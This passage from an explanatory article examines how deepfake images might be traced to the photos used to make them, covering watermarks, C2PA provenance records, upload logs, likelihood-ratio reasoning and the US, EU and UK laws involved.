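where B(x) describes how that photo's pixels respond to changes at the narrowest layer. Every photo with the same code gets the same Δ, which shifts the whole collection in a consistent direction. A model trained on the collection tends to learn the shift. Li and colleagues didn't train the encoder to survive fine-tuning, and expected the marks to do so because of this consistency.

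To test HMARK on faces, researchers marked 10,000 photos and used them to train a LoRA for a diffusion model that generates celebrity portraits. They then ran a decoder on the LoRA's pictures.

| Length of code | Accuracy in detecting a mark | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.57% | 95.07% |
| 16 bits | 99.50% | 93.73% |
| 32 bits | 90.71% | 68.70% |

Longer codes are harder for the model to learn. Even at 16 bits, the whole code would be correct in only about 35 percent of pictures if errors were independent. The owner could generate many pictures and take the most common value of each bit, but this wouldn't correct a bit that the model had learned wrongly. Li and colleagues raised the accuracy for 32-bit codes above 90 percent with an error-correcting code, which uses some of the bits for checking and leaves fewer to identify the owner.

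The fairest check for false alarms used a model trained on the same photos without watermarks. The detector wrongly flagged 6.07 percent of the pictures that model generated, so a single flagged picture isn't enough for an accusation.

This experiment differs greatly from training a LoRA of one person. Li and colleagues trained their LoRA only on marked photos. Detection worked about as well with 1,000 photos as with 10,000, but a typical set for one person has about 15. They trained the LoRA for 9,000 steps, and with fewer than 2,000, it reproduced less than 80 percent of the bits in an 8-bit code. They also used a model that works directly on pixels, and they note that latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, may need extra training.

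An owner could narrow down where someone got the photos by using a different code for each place they share them, such as one for Instagram and another for an employer. Giving every photo its own code would probably fail, because a LoRA trained on the photos would blend the shifts from all the codes. The same could happen if the photos came from several accounts.

### How often codes match by chance

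A decoder usually returns some string of bits even when a picture has no mark. If someone compares that string with a large register of codes, a few will match quite well by luck. For a code of n bits, the chance that an unrelated code agrees in at least m places is

P = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from m to n

Suppose a register of 32-bit watermark codes accepts a match if at least 28 bits agree, to allow for reading errors. There are 35,960 ways for exactly 28 bits to agree, 4,960 for 29, 496 for 30, 32 for 31, and one for all 32. That makes 41,449 out of 4,294,967,296 possible strings, or about 1 in 100,000. A search of a million registered codes would therefore give about ten false matches for each unmarked picture.

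| Bits that must agree | Chance for one unrelated code | Expected false matches among a million codes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 32 | 1 in 40 | 25,000 |
| 28 of 32 | 1 in 104,000 | 10 |
| 30 of 32 | 1 in 8.1 million | 0.1 |
| 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.0002 |
| 56 of 64 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 0.0003 |

Without error correction, HMARK's 32-bit codes are read with 68.70 percent accuracy, so typically 22 bits are correct. A register that required 28 matching bits would miss most true owners, while one that required only 22 would return about 25,000 false matches along with the right one.

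A stricter threshold also rejects more true codes, even when the decoder is good. The 32-bit version of LIDMark has a bit error rate of 3.26 percent. If errors were independent, a threshold of 28 bits would accept more than 99 percent of true codes, while requiring all 32 would reject about two-thirds of them. Longer codes are a better solution. A 64-bit code with the same tolerance for errors, at least 56 of 64 bits matching, reduces the expected number of false matches from ten to 0.0003. WaveGuard already stores 128 bits, but in the base photo, where they don't identify the source of the face.

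The chance of a false match depends on the number of comparisons as much as on the length of the code. If Anna checks one suspicious picture for only her own code, that chance is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one false match grows with every further picture she checks.

False matches may also fall repeatedly on the same people. When Li and colleagues ran their decoder on pictures from the model trained on unmarked photos, its output agreed with the 8-bit code only 30.27 percent of the time. Random guesses would agree about half the time, so the decoder seems to output certain bits more often than others when a picture has no watermark. As long as the register assigns codes at random, the average number of false matches is still the one in the table. But an owner whose code resembles the decoder's most common output would be falsely matched again and again. The operator of a register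 could first run the decoder on many unmarked pictures and retire the codes that come up too often.

### Photos without a mark

Photos already online have no mark, and adding one to the original file doesn't change the copies other people have saved. The owner also can't mark photos that other people take and post. If someone makes a LoRA from 15 photos of a woman who marked only the three newest, 20 percent of the set is marked. At that level, DIAGNOSIS barely passed its threshold on the Pokémon pictures.

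In February 2026, researchers reported that image-to-image models can remove several protections of this kind. Even if a person has marked every photo she posted, finding no mark in an AI-generated picture is therefore weak evidence that nobody used her photos.

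## Records made when the picture is generated

An online image service receives the identity photo before it generates the picture, so it can record which file it used. An investigator then doesn't have to infer the source from faint traces, as long as the service made the record and the investigator can find it from the picture. The service can attach the record to the picture's file, hide a mark in the pixels that leads to the record, or keep the record on its own servers.

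### Signed records in the file

The best-known standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition calls the record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the general public.

A manifest contains statements about the picture, called assertions. One might give the program that made the picture, and another might describe a photo that the program used. For each assertion, the program computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. Another part of the manifest, the claim, lists the address and hash of each assertion, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*. The signer, often the company that runs the program, then signs the claim with a private key:

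signature = Sign(private key, claim), where the claim includes H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)

H is the hash function and a₁ to aₙ are the assertions. If someone changes a₂, it no longer matches its hash. If they also replace the hash, the signature check fails.

One assertion must contain a hash of the picture file, excluding the part that holds the manifest. C2PA calls this a hard binding. It lets a reader check that the manifest belongs to this file and that nobody has changed the file since.

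Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls input files "ingredients" and defines three relationships they can have to the finished picture. A "parentOf" ingredient is a file that someone opened and edited, a "componentOf" ingredient is one they placed in the picture, and an "inputTo" ingredient is one they fed into a process such as an AI model. In a face swap, the base photo would naturally be the parent and the identity photo an input. A picture from a reference-image generator would have the identity photo as an input and no parent.

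C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to the current version, 2.4, recommends a separate "inputTo" entry for each reference image, each prompt and the settings. Its sample settings include the random seed and the number of denoising steps. Such a record would remove two of the main obstacles to re-creating a picture, the unknown seed and the unknown prompt. An investigator with access to the model could then test candidate photos even if the manifest didn't include the identity photo.

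How much a reader can learn about the photo depends on what the service puts in the ingredient entry.

| What the entry includes | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| A title, such as "portrait.jpg" | Learn that the service recorded an input with that name |
| A small preview | Recognise the photo, though perhaps not distinguish it from another frame of the same burst |
| A full copy of the photo | Compare it with candidate photos |
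| The web address and hash of a copy stored elsewhere | Compute the hash of a candidate file and see whether it matches |
| The photo's own manifest | Follow the photo back to the camera or program that signed it |

All of these are optional in version 2.2, which requires only the relationship field. The 2026 guide is stricter. For instance, if a reference photo has its own manifest, the entry has to refer to it. But the guide describes itself as guidance, and the specification takes precedence. A program can also declare that it has listed every action performed on the picture, but this declaration doesn't cover input files. A valid manifest that lists no identity photo therefore doesn't prove that the tool didn't use one.

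A matching hash is close to conclusive about which file the entry describes, but a failed match is much weaker evidence that a photo wasn't used. If the maker used a copy that a website had resized, its hash will be completely different from that of the woman's original file, although both files show the same shot.

For a LoRA, an "inputTo" entry can refer to the training data, with hashes that cover each folder. A picture made with the LoRA would then carry a record of the whole fine-tuning set. The program that generates the picture would need this information to add the record, and a LoRA from a sharing site may come without it.

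### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. C2PA (2025) says the same about Content Credentials and adds that provenance is not always complete. A signed ingredient entry is in effect a statement by the service, so its value depends on the service's honesty and how its software works.

Some entries carry less weight than others. The specification has separate lists for assertions the signer makes and assertions it gathers from elsewhere, such as information a user typed in. The signer isn't responsible for the gathered assertions, so an investigator should check which list contains the identity photo.

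The identity photo's manifest needs a separate check. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients*, part of the documentation for a C2PA software kit, explains that the kit validates an ingredient's credentials when someone adds the ingredient. Checking the finished picture doesn't repeat that validation, so the picture's manifest can be valid even if the identity photo's manifest is not.

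The specification also allows a program to delete some assertions from the picture's old manifest, including ingredient entries, when someone uses the picture as an ingredient in a new one. The new claim must list what kind of assertion was deleted. A reader would learn that there had been an ingredient entry, but not which photo it described.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper based on a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. An ingredient entry is still a very good lead for tracing, but it is sensible to confirm it by re-creating the picture or checking the service's own log.

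### Watermarks in the output

A screenshot contains the picture but not its manifest. C2PA addresses this with a "soft binding", which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's content. The soft binding can help someone find a copy of the manifest if one still exists in a database.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a watermark of this type that generators put in the pixels. In October 2026, Google opened a public website for checking files. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to recognise content made with tools from Google or its partners, and *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists those partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. For an image, the site returns only "detected" or "not detected". A positive result means a tool using SynthID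 probably made or edited the picture, but this narrows the search very little because Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the picture may come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Google doesn't publish error rates for the site. For a related version, SynthID-O, DeepMind's researchers reported detecting 99.72 percent of marked images under the worst alterations they tested, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

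SynthID-O also stores a 136-bit message in a 512 × 512 pixel image, according to PPC Land. The message distinguishes one deployment or customer from another. The detector can sometimes find the mark even when the message is too damaged to read. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes other watermarks that identify the particular model.

A service can also put a user's own watermark in every picture they generate. In *Spread them Apart* (2025), the service gives each user a public watermark and a secret key when they register. To trace a picture, the service uses the secret key to extract a watermark and compares it with the registered one. It counts a match if the two are either very similar or very different. Unrelated strings of bits agree in about half their places, so if two strings disagree almost everywhere, someone may have flipped the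 bits to remove the mark. Accepting both extremes doubles the chance of a false match.

None of these marks shows which identity photo was used. If a user makes 300 pictures from 40 photos, all 300 carry the same user watermark. To trace a picture to its photo, the service would have to put a different number in each picture and keep a table matching each number to an upload. A 136-bit message has about 9 × 10⁴⁰ possible values, which is more than enough.

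A watermark can also incriminate the wrong person. *MetaSeal* (2025) warns that if a service uses the same pattern for many pictures, someone can extract it and copy it onto an unrelated image. It proposes a watermark that depends on the picture's content and that others can verify cryptographically. Without such protection, a user watermark alone shouldn't decide a case.

### Upload logs

The service's log is the record most likely to contain the identity photo. A useful entry would include the account, the time, the uploaded files, the prompt, the seed, the model version and any number hidden in the finished picture. If the service ran the job again from that entry and got the same picture, that would be strong evidence that the entry was correct.

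A service needs the uploaded photo only while it makes the picture. How long it keeps the photo afterwards depends on its policy, which can differ between a company's free app and its paid interface for businesses. Deleting a picture from a user's history may not delete the upload from the company's backups. An investigator therefore needs the policy that applied to that product on the day of the upload.

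A site that only hosts LoRAs doesn't need to receive the training photos, but one that trains them for its users must hold the whole fine-tuning set at least until training ends. If a site also lets visitors generate pictures, it can record which LoRA made each one. Together, the training and generation records would establish both parts of a set-level claim, which a membership test can't do.

The person who uploaded the photos may be able to download the log, but has little reason to help. Police and courts can order a company in their jurisdiction to hand it over. The woman in the picture usually isn't a customer, so she may have to get the log through the police or a court. It makes sense for her to ask the company straight away to preserve the relevant entries, before it deletes them on schedule.

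### One portrait, two ways of making the picture

Suppose a man downloads a portrait of Clara from her employer's website to make a picture of her at a party she never attended. He could upload the portrait to a service that writes C2PA manifests, adds a numbered watermark and keeps a log. Or he could run a reference-image generator with publicly downloadable weights on his own computer and post a screenshot of the result.

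| Record | Service, original file | Service, screenshot | Private computer, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | In the file | Lost, unless a database has a copy | None |
| Generator's watermark | Present | Probably present | None, unless the program adds one |
| Service's upload log | Available until deletion | Available until deletion | None |
| Files on his computer | Perhaps the portrait and the picture | Perhaps the portrait and the picture | Perhaps the portrait, picture, prompt and seed |
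| Social media site's record of who posted it | Perhaps available | Perhaps available | Perhaps available |

If he uses the service and posts the original file, Clara may find her portrait in the manifest herself. If she has only a screenshot, she needs the company to read the number in the watermark and look it up in its log to find the uploaded portrait. If the company has already deleted the portrait, the number may still lead to his account, but the log can no longer show which photo he used.

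If he works on his own computer, no company has a record of the upload. The program might add a watermark by default, but he can often turn that off. The best remaining evidence is probably on his computer, and investigators have to identify him before they can search it. Until then, Clara has to rely on methods that compare the picture with her own photos.

A screenshot of the picture may later acquire a valid manifest, for example if a news site signs its copy. The signature can be genuine, but the recorded history may begin with the screenshot. Readers could easily mistake the manifest for evidence of how the picture was made.

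### The privacy objection

A log that would help Clara also contains the faces of people who are not involved in any abuse. Many of them never agreed to the upload, because someone else supplied the photo. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government could use the log to find out who uploaded pictures of whom. Putting the photo in the manifest avoids a central store but gives a copy to everyone who downloads the picture. C2PA's guide warns that prompts, reference images and other inputs may contain personal information. For prompts, it recommends getting the author's consent, but the person in a reference photo may not be the person who wrote the prompt.

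Provenance records can also expose people who don't use AI. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the resulting records could reveal who she is.

One reply is that a service can delete the photo and keep only a keyed hash:

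t = H(k, photo)

Here k is a secret key and t is the stored code. When Clara submits her portrait, the service computes t for it and looks for a match in the log. Anyone who stole the log would also need k to test public photos against it, which they wouldn't need if the service used an ordinary hash. The service can limit the damage further by deleting the codes after a short time. Google's SynthID site similarly deletes each file uploaded for checking once it has returned the result, and keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

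This reduces the risk considerably, but whoever controls the key can still test any photo. A government could demand to know which accounts had uploaded a particular protester's portrait, and the service could answer even if it had kept no images. An outside body could hold the key and approve each search, though people would then have to trust that body.

Like ordinary hashes, keyed hashes match only identical files. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it would be better at matching resized copies, but it would also reveal more about the photo and could confuse two frames of a burst. Applying a key to a perceptual hash doesn't combine the advantages of both, because even a small difference between two perceptual hashes produces unrelated keyed codes.

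Deleting photos sooner limits how many a thief could take, but it also leaves less time to trace a fake. Suppose a service receives 100,000 photos of people a day. A thief could take 3 million at once if the service keeps them for 30 days, compared with 100,000 if it keeps them for one day. Someone who discovers a fake after six weeks gets no help from either policy. The service could keep the codes for longer than the photos, which would help people who still have the exact file.

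Many people planning abuse would not appear in a service's logs, however long it kept them, because they can generate the pictures on a private computer instead. The service would still record its ordinary customers' uploads.

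## How strong the evidence from a match is

When someone makes a picture on a private computer, there may be little evidence of its source beyond a test score. A re-creation may match the picture unusually closely, or a membership test may give a photo a score of 0.94. To interpret either result, an investigator needs to know how often a photo the tool didn't use would score just as high, because the score itself is not the probability that the tool used the photo.

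### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | the tool used this photo) / P(evidence | the tool did not use it)

A ratio of 1 favours neither side, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the tool did not use the photo. The denominator is incomplete until someone specifies what the tool used instead. Suppose a test passes 90 percent of the photos a tool used, and one of Clara's portraits, photo A, has passed it.

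| What the tool used instead of photo A | Chance that photo A passes anyway | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The next frame of the same burst | 45% | 2 |
| A photo of Clara from another day | 0.09% | 1,000 |
| A photo of a lookalike | 0.009% | 10,000 |
| A photo of a stranger | 0.0009% | 100,000 |

An expert could truthfully report any of these ratios for the same result. If everyone agrees that the picture shows Clara, the last two rows are irrelevant, even if their ratios are large. Ordinary face recognition has the same problem. A match might be a million times more probable for a photo of Clara than for a photo of a stranger, but about equally probable for any clear photo of her.

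A practice manual from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) also calls for examiners to state the alternative. As quoted in *Domain-Specific Forensic Process Models for Media Forensics* (Krätzer, 2024), it says that examiners should formulate propositions in pairs, such as the views of the two parties. Here the pair might be "the tool used photo A" and "the tool used a photo of Clara from another day".

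Reporting only that a photo passed the threshold also leaves out information, since a score far beyond the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one just past it. With enough test data, an examiner can instead calculate the ratio for the exact score, as the Likelihood Ratio Attack does to test whether a model was trained on a given example.

### Two hundred candidate photos

A likelihood ratio shows how far the evidence should change the odds, so the result depends on the odds before the test:

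odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

Suppose Clara has posted 200 photos, all from different days, and the tool certainly used one of them, with each equally likely. The odds that it used photo A are 1 to 199. If photo A passes the test, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the odds become 1,000 to 199, or about 5 to 1. The probability that the tool used photo A is then 1,000/1,199, or 83 percent.

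Counting cases gives the same answer. In 200,000 cases like this, the tool used photo A in 1,000, and the photo passes in 900 of those. It also passes by chance in about 179 of the other 199,000 cases. So 900 of about 1,079 passes, or roughly 83%, are correct.

An unused photo would pass only about once in 1,000 tests, but this means a photo that passes is the right one with 99.9 percent probability only if the odds were even before the test. Lawyers and statisticians use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for inferring that probability from the pass rate alone.

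Testing the other 199 photos helps, because each photo that fails becomes about ten times less likely to be the source. If all of them fail, the probability that photo A is the source rises to 98 percent. But this assumes that the source is one of the 200 photos. The table shows the probabilities when the source may be a photo Clara doesn't have, such as a friend's photo from another day.

| Chance beforehand that the true photo is outside the set | Photo A passes, others not tested | Photo A passes, all others fail |
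|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 71% | 82% |
| 90% | 33% | 35% |

Ruling out photos in the folder does little to rule out photos elsewhere. At 90 percent, photo A is probably the wrong photo even though it passed and every other candidate failed.

Near-duplicates also make it harder to identify the exact file. If Clara's friend took another frame half a second after photo A, and the tool was just as likely to have used it, the probability that the tool used photo A falls from 83 percent to 59 percent. It is much safer to claim that the tool used a photo from that moment, because the probability that it used one of the two frames is 88 percent.

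Other evidence can change the starting odds. If a suspect's computer shows that he downloaded only five of the 200 photos, including photo A, the starting odds might be 1 to 4. The same test result then raises the probability to 99.6 percent. It makes sense for the examiner to report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which hears the rest of the case. If the examiner already included the downloads in the figure, the court may count them twice.

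### Why AUC is a poor guide in court

A single AUC can describe tests of very different value as evidence. Consider two invented tests, each with an AUC of 0.90:

- Test 1 scores 80 percent of used photos above every unused photo, and can't distinguish the other 20 percent from unused ones.
- Test 2 scores every used photo above 80 percent of unused photos, but can't distinguish used photos from the remaining 20 percent, which come from the same photo sessions.

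At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, Test 1 identifies 80 percent of used photos, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 800. With Test 2, the ratio never exceeds 5. Raising the threshold doesn't increase it, because that removes used photos and same-session photos at the same rate. If the defence says that the tool used another shot from the same session, a pass on Test 2 has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't support either side.

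The false positive rate also depends on which unused photos the researchers tested. If only 2 percent of them had come from the same sessions as the used photos, Test 2 would have had an AUC of 0.99 and a likelihood ratio of up to 50, without being any better at telling apart photos from the same session. The unused photos in a test should therefore include those a defendant could plausibly name, such as other shots from the same session. A test of a LoRA also needs comparison models trained without the disputed photo.

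Establishing a high likelihood ratio takes a lot of testing. If a test makes no false matches in n independent trials, its true false-match rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 200 trials, that is 1.5 percent. A test that catches 90 percent of used photos would then have a demonstrated likelihood ratio of only 60. To support a ratio of 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,300 trials on near-misses with no false matches. Testing 3,300 photos of only ten people would not provide that many independent trials, because a test may repeatedly make false matches on the same person's face.

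An examiner who has run 200 trials should not report a ratio in the millions. A bell curve fitted to a few hundred scores can produce such a ratio, but the figure depends on the shape of the curve far beyond any score the laboratory has observed.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

An investigator may multiply two likelihood ratios if both concern the same pair of propositions and the two pieces of evidence are independent under each proposition. Independence here means that if we assume either proposition is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other.

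A trainable watermark and a service's log can come close to this. Suppose the claim is that a picture came from a LoRA trained on Clara's marked album. The detection and false positive rates from FT-SHIELD's small face test give a ratio of about 80. Suppose also that a service's log shows someone training a LoRA on that album and generating a picture shortly before the disputed one appeared. If such an entry is 50 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, its ratio is 50. The detector can err because of patterns in the pixels, and the log can mislead because several people trained on the album that week. There is little reason for these errors to occur together, so the ratios can be multiplied to give a combined ratio of about 80 × 50 = 4,000.

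If the investigator had found the log entry by reading a number that the service hid in the picture, the entry would not independently confirm that number, because one misread digit could lead to the wrong customer. Running the logged job again would be a much better check.

Two scores from the same face embedding are a clear case where multiplication is wrong. If u and v are embeddings of length 1, the distance between them follows directly from their cosine similarity:

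‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The similarity score determines the distance score, so the two together are no stronger evidence than either one alone. If each has a likelihood ratio of 90, the pair also has a ratio of 90, which gives a photo from Clara's set of 200 a 31 percent probability of being the source. Multiplying the two ratios would give 8,100 and wrongly raise the probability to 98 percent.

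Scores from two different face-recognition networks are usually only partly independent, because the same pose or lighting can mislead both, so the networks should be tested together. Suppose each network passes 90 percent of used photos and 1 percent of near-misses, a ratio of 90. If 85 percent of used photos and 0.6 percent of near-misses pass both, a photo that passes both has a ratio of 0.85/0.006, or about 142. This is higher than the ratio for one network but far below the 8,100 that comes from multiplying the two ratios as if the networks were independent.

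### What courts ask of a forensic method

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's scientific evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges also use the criteria from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, including whether the method has been tested and whether its error rate is known.

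Matching sensor noise to a camera has passed this kind of review. According to Krätzer, a computer scientist who calls his reading of the law a layman's, researchers described the approach in 2005, and large-scale testing continued until 2009. The US Air Force Research Laboratory then paid for a version that the FBI could use. In August 2011, a federal judge in Alabama accepted it in *United States v. Railey*. An independent expert had also examined the metadata of the same images and got a consistent result.

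Krätzer writes that very few other methods in media forensics have achieved this since. He blames the way universities fund research, which rewards papers based on laboratory demonstrations and leaves little money for turning those demonstrations into tested tools. Tracing a face to a photo is at a much earlier stage than sensor-noise analysis was in 2011. The abstracts of the Fraunhofer studies, for example, give no error rate.

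He also lists reproducibility, auditability and contestability as newer requirements for results from machine learning. Re-creating a face swap can do well on all three if the examiner keeps the candidate photos, the software version and the settings. The other side's expert can then repeat the work and add photos that the first examiner left out. A secret watermark detector is harder to challenge, because a defendant cannot check its error rate if nobody outside the company can test it. Publishing the detector could help people remove the watermark, but a court could let the defendant's expert test it under a confidentiality order.

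### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers experts, but a police technician might run a tracing program and show the court its output without knowing how the program works. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The first version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026.

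According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department objected that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply. Others thought it was needed. Many commentators, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

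In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but recommended no action on it for now. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, and it ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

The draft note that accompanies the rule is a useful checklist for tracing methods, even though it has no legal force. It suggests that courts consider whether:

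- the training data represents the population involved in the case
- someone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- the system keeps records that allow others to reproduce or audit the output
- independent evaluators have tested the system, and the opponent has access to it
- the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

The similarity requirement would be the hardest for most current methods to meet. A study that separates photos of different celebrities doesn't validate a claim about which of two portraits of Clara a tool used. The note allows more flexibility for methods that nobody can fully explain. It says courts should usually reject them, but an expert may overcome the problem by showing how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate.

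The committee that oversees all the federal rules sent Rule 707 back for further study in June 2026, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. The delay may matter less for photo tracing than for other uses of AI, since a jury can make little use of a likelihood ratio unless an expert explains the alternative hypothesis behind it, and Rule 702 already applies when an expert presents the result.

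### Court cases so far

US courts have little experience with deepfake disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey in which 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded said that a litigant had challenged a photo, video or audio recording as a deepfake. These disputes were about whether the material was genuine. Furman's report gives no example of a court deciding which photos someone used to make a fake.

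Surveys and court records can miss relevant cases. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case and gave no reason on the docket, and the rulemakers learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for disputed recordings. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Photo tracing could be very useful at the first step, because the base photo of an alleged face swap would be much stronger evidence than a general claim that the picture looks fake.

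According to Brinsa, the September 2026 version of the draft makes an exception for anyone who brings a fake to court in order to show that it is fake. Clara would be in that position if she sued the man who made the party picture. She would still have to prove her account of how he made it, and any expert who named photo A would have to satisfy Rule 702.

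## What tracing would change about accountability

Even if a court accepts that a tool used photo A, it still has to decide who is responsible for the picture. Several people and companies may have played a part, and the court would learn something different about each of them from a reliable trace.

| Party | What a reliable trace could show | What would still need proof |
|---|---|---|
| Person who made the picture | The tool used a photo that this person had | This person ran the tool |
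| Maker of a LoRA | The fine-tuning set included the victim's photos | Who trained the LoRA, and what they expected others to do with it |
| Site hosting the picture or the LoRA | Very little, since the site didn't choose the photo | The site knew about the material or failed in a legal duty |
| App or model developer | Its software made the picture | The software lacked adequate safeguards |
| People who had access to the photo | The picture came from a photo they held | One of them used it or passed it on |

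Tracing an AI-generated picture to a photo doesn't identify the person who used the photo. Clara's portrait is on her employer's website, where anyone could have downloaded it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes the 2023 case that prompted a US law on intimate images, in which classmates made fake explicit images of two high school students from public photos on the students' social media profiles. Tracing those images to particular photos would not have shown which classmates made the fakes.

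Investigators usually identify the maker from a record of something he did, such as an upload, a payment to an app or a post from his account. The trace becomes more useful once they have a suspect. If police find 300 photos of Clara on his computer, he may say that he only collected them. That is harder to believe if the fake traces back to one of those photos, especially one that few other people had.

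One person may train a LoRA on photos of an actress and upload it to a sharing site, where a stranger downloads it and uses it to make pornography of her. Tracing could connect the resulting picture to the LoRA and the LoRA to the photos, but it wouldn't show what the LoRA's maker expected other people to do with it. The file's name, description and sample pictures are better evidence of that.

One traced picture is weak evidence that an app's developer did something wrong, because even an app with good safeguards will sometimes produce pictures its developer tried to prevent. A regulator can learn more by running the app on volunteers' photos and counting how often it refuses.

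### Laws that depend on the person shown

For intimate images, a victim usually does not need the original photo to prove her case, because the main laws concern who the picture shows and whether she consented. Helping her prove it is therefore a weak reason for photo-level tracing.

In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. This means an intimate picture, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. The person is identifiable if the picture displays her face, her likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. For an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that:

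- she did not consent to publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting
- the picture is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

None of this requires the identity photo. Publication carries a maximum prison sentence of two years if the victim is an adult and three if she is a minor. Threats are a separate offence. Someone who trains a LoRA and keeps the results to himself has not committed the publication offence.

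The Act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. A platform must take down an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim has to sign the request, say where the picture is, state in good faith that she didn't consent, and give her contact details. She doesn't have to explain how the picture was made.

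The base photo can matter more than the identity photo under the Take It Down Act. Suppose a defendant says that a nude picture of Clara is genuine and that she published it herself. Finding the base photo, with another woman's face on the same body, would disprove that and reveal a second possible victim. The law firm C.A. Goldberg, in *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act*, considers it unclear whether the law protects the woman whose body appears without her face. A tool such as FaceTracer might be able to name her, but that might not bring her within the law, because the Act's test is whether the picture itself displays a distinguishing feature of hers.

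The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps applies to AI systems as well as to what people do with them. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amends the AI Act to include the ban, which covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

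A company may not put such a system on the market if the system is intended to produce this material. It also may not do so if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A regulator would have to examine the system's design and safeguards, and knowing which photo one user uploaded would help little with that.

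According to the preamble to the EU regulation, a depiction counts as realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, even if it doesn't fully match how she really looks. A developer therefore can't avoid the ban by pointing out that the app got her chin or figure wrong.

The ban covers individual users less fully. It forbids a "deployer" to use a system to make this material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people using AI for personal, non-professional activities. National criminal law probably governs someone who makes such pictures at home for their own purposes. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

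In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state without her consent. The words "appears to show" extend the offence to fakes. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors don't have to prove publication for this offence, as they still do under the US law. But they do have to connect the defendant to creating or requesting the picture, and a trace to the source photo alone can't do that. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit of sexual deepfakes of European politicians, note that newly enacted UK rules require websites to remove such images within 48 hours.

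These laws wouldn't help Clara with the party picture, because she is fully dressed in it, but a law Denmark is preparing might. According to AEPO-ARTIS's unofficial translation, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), the draft protects all people, including foreign nationals, against realistic digitally generated imitations of their personal characteristics, whether or not the imitations are sexual. The law would again depend on whom the picture imitates, so Clara wouldn't need to find the photo.

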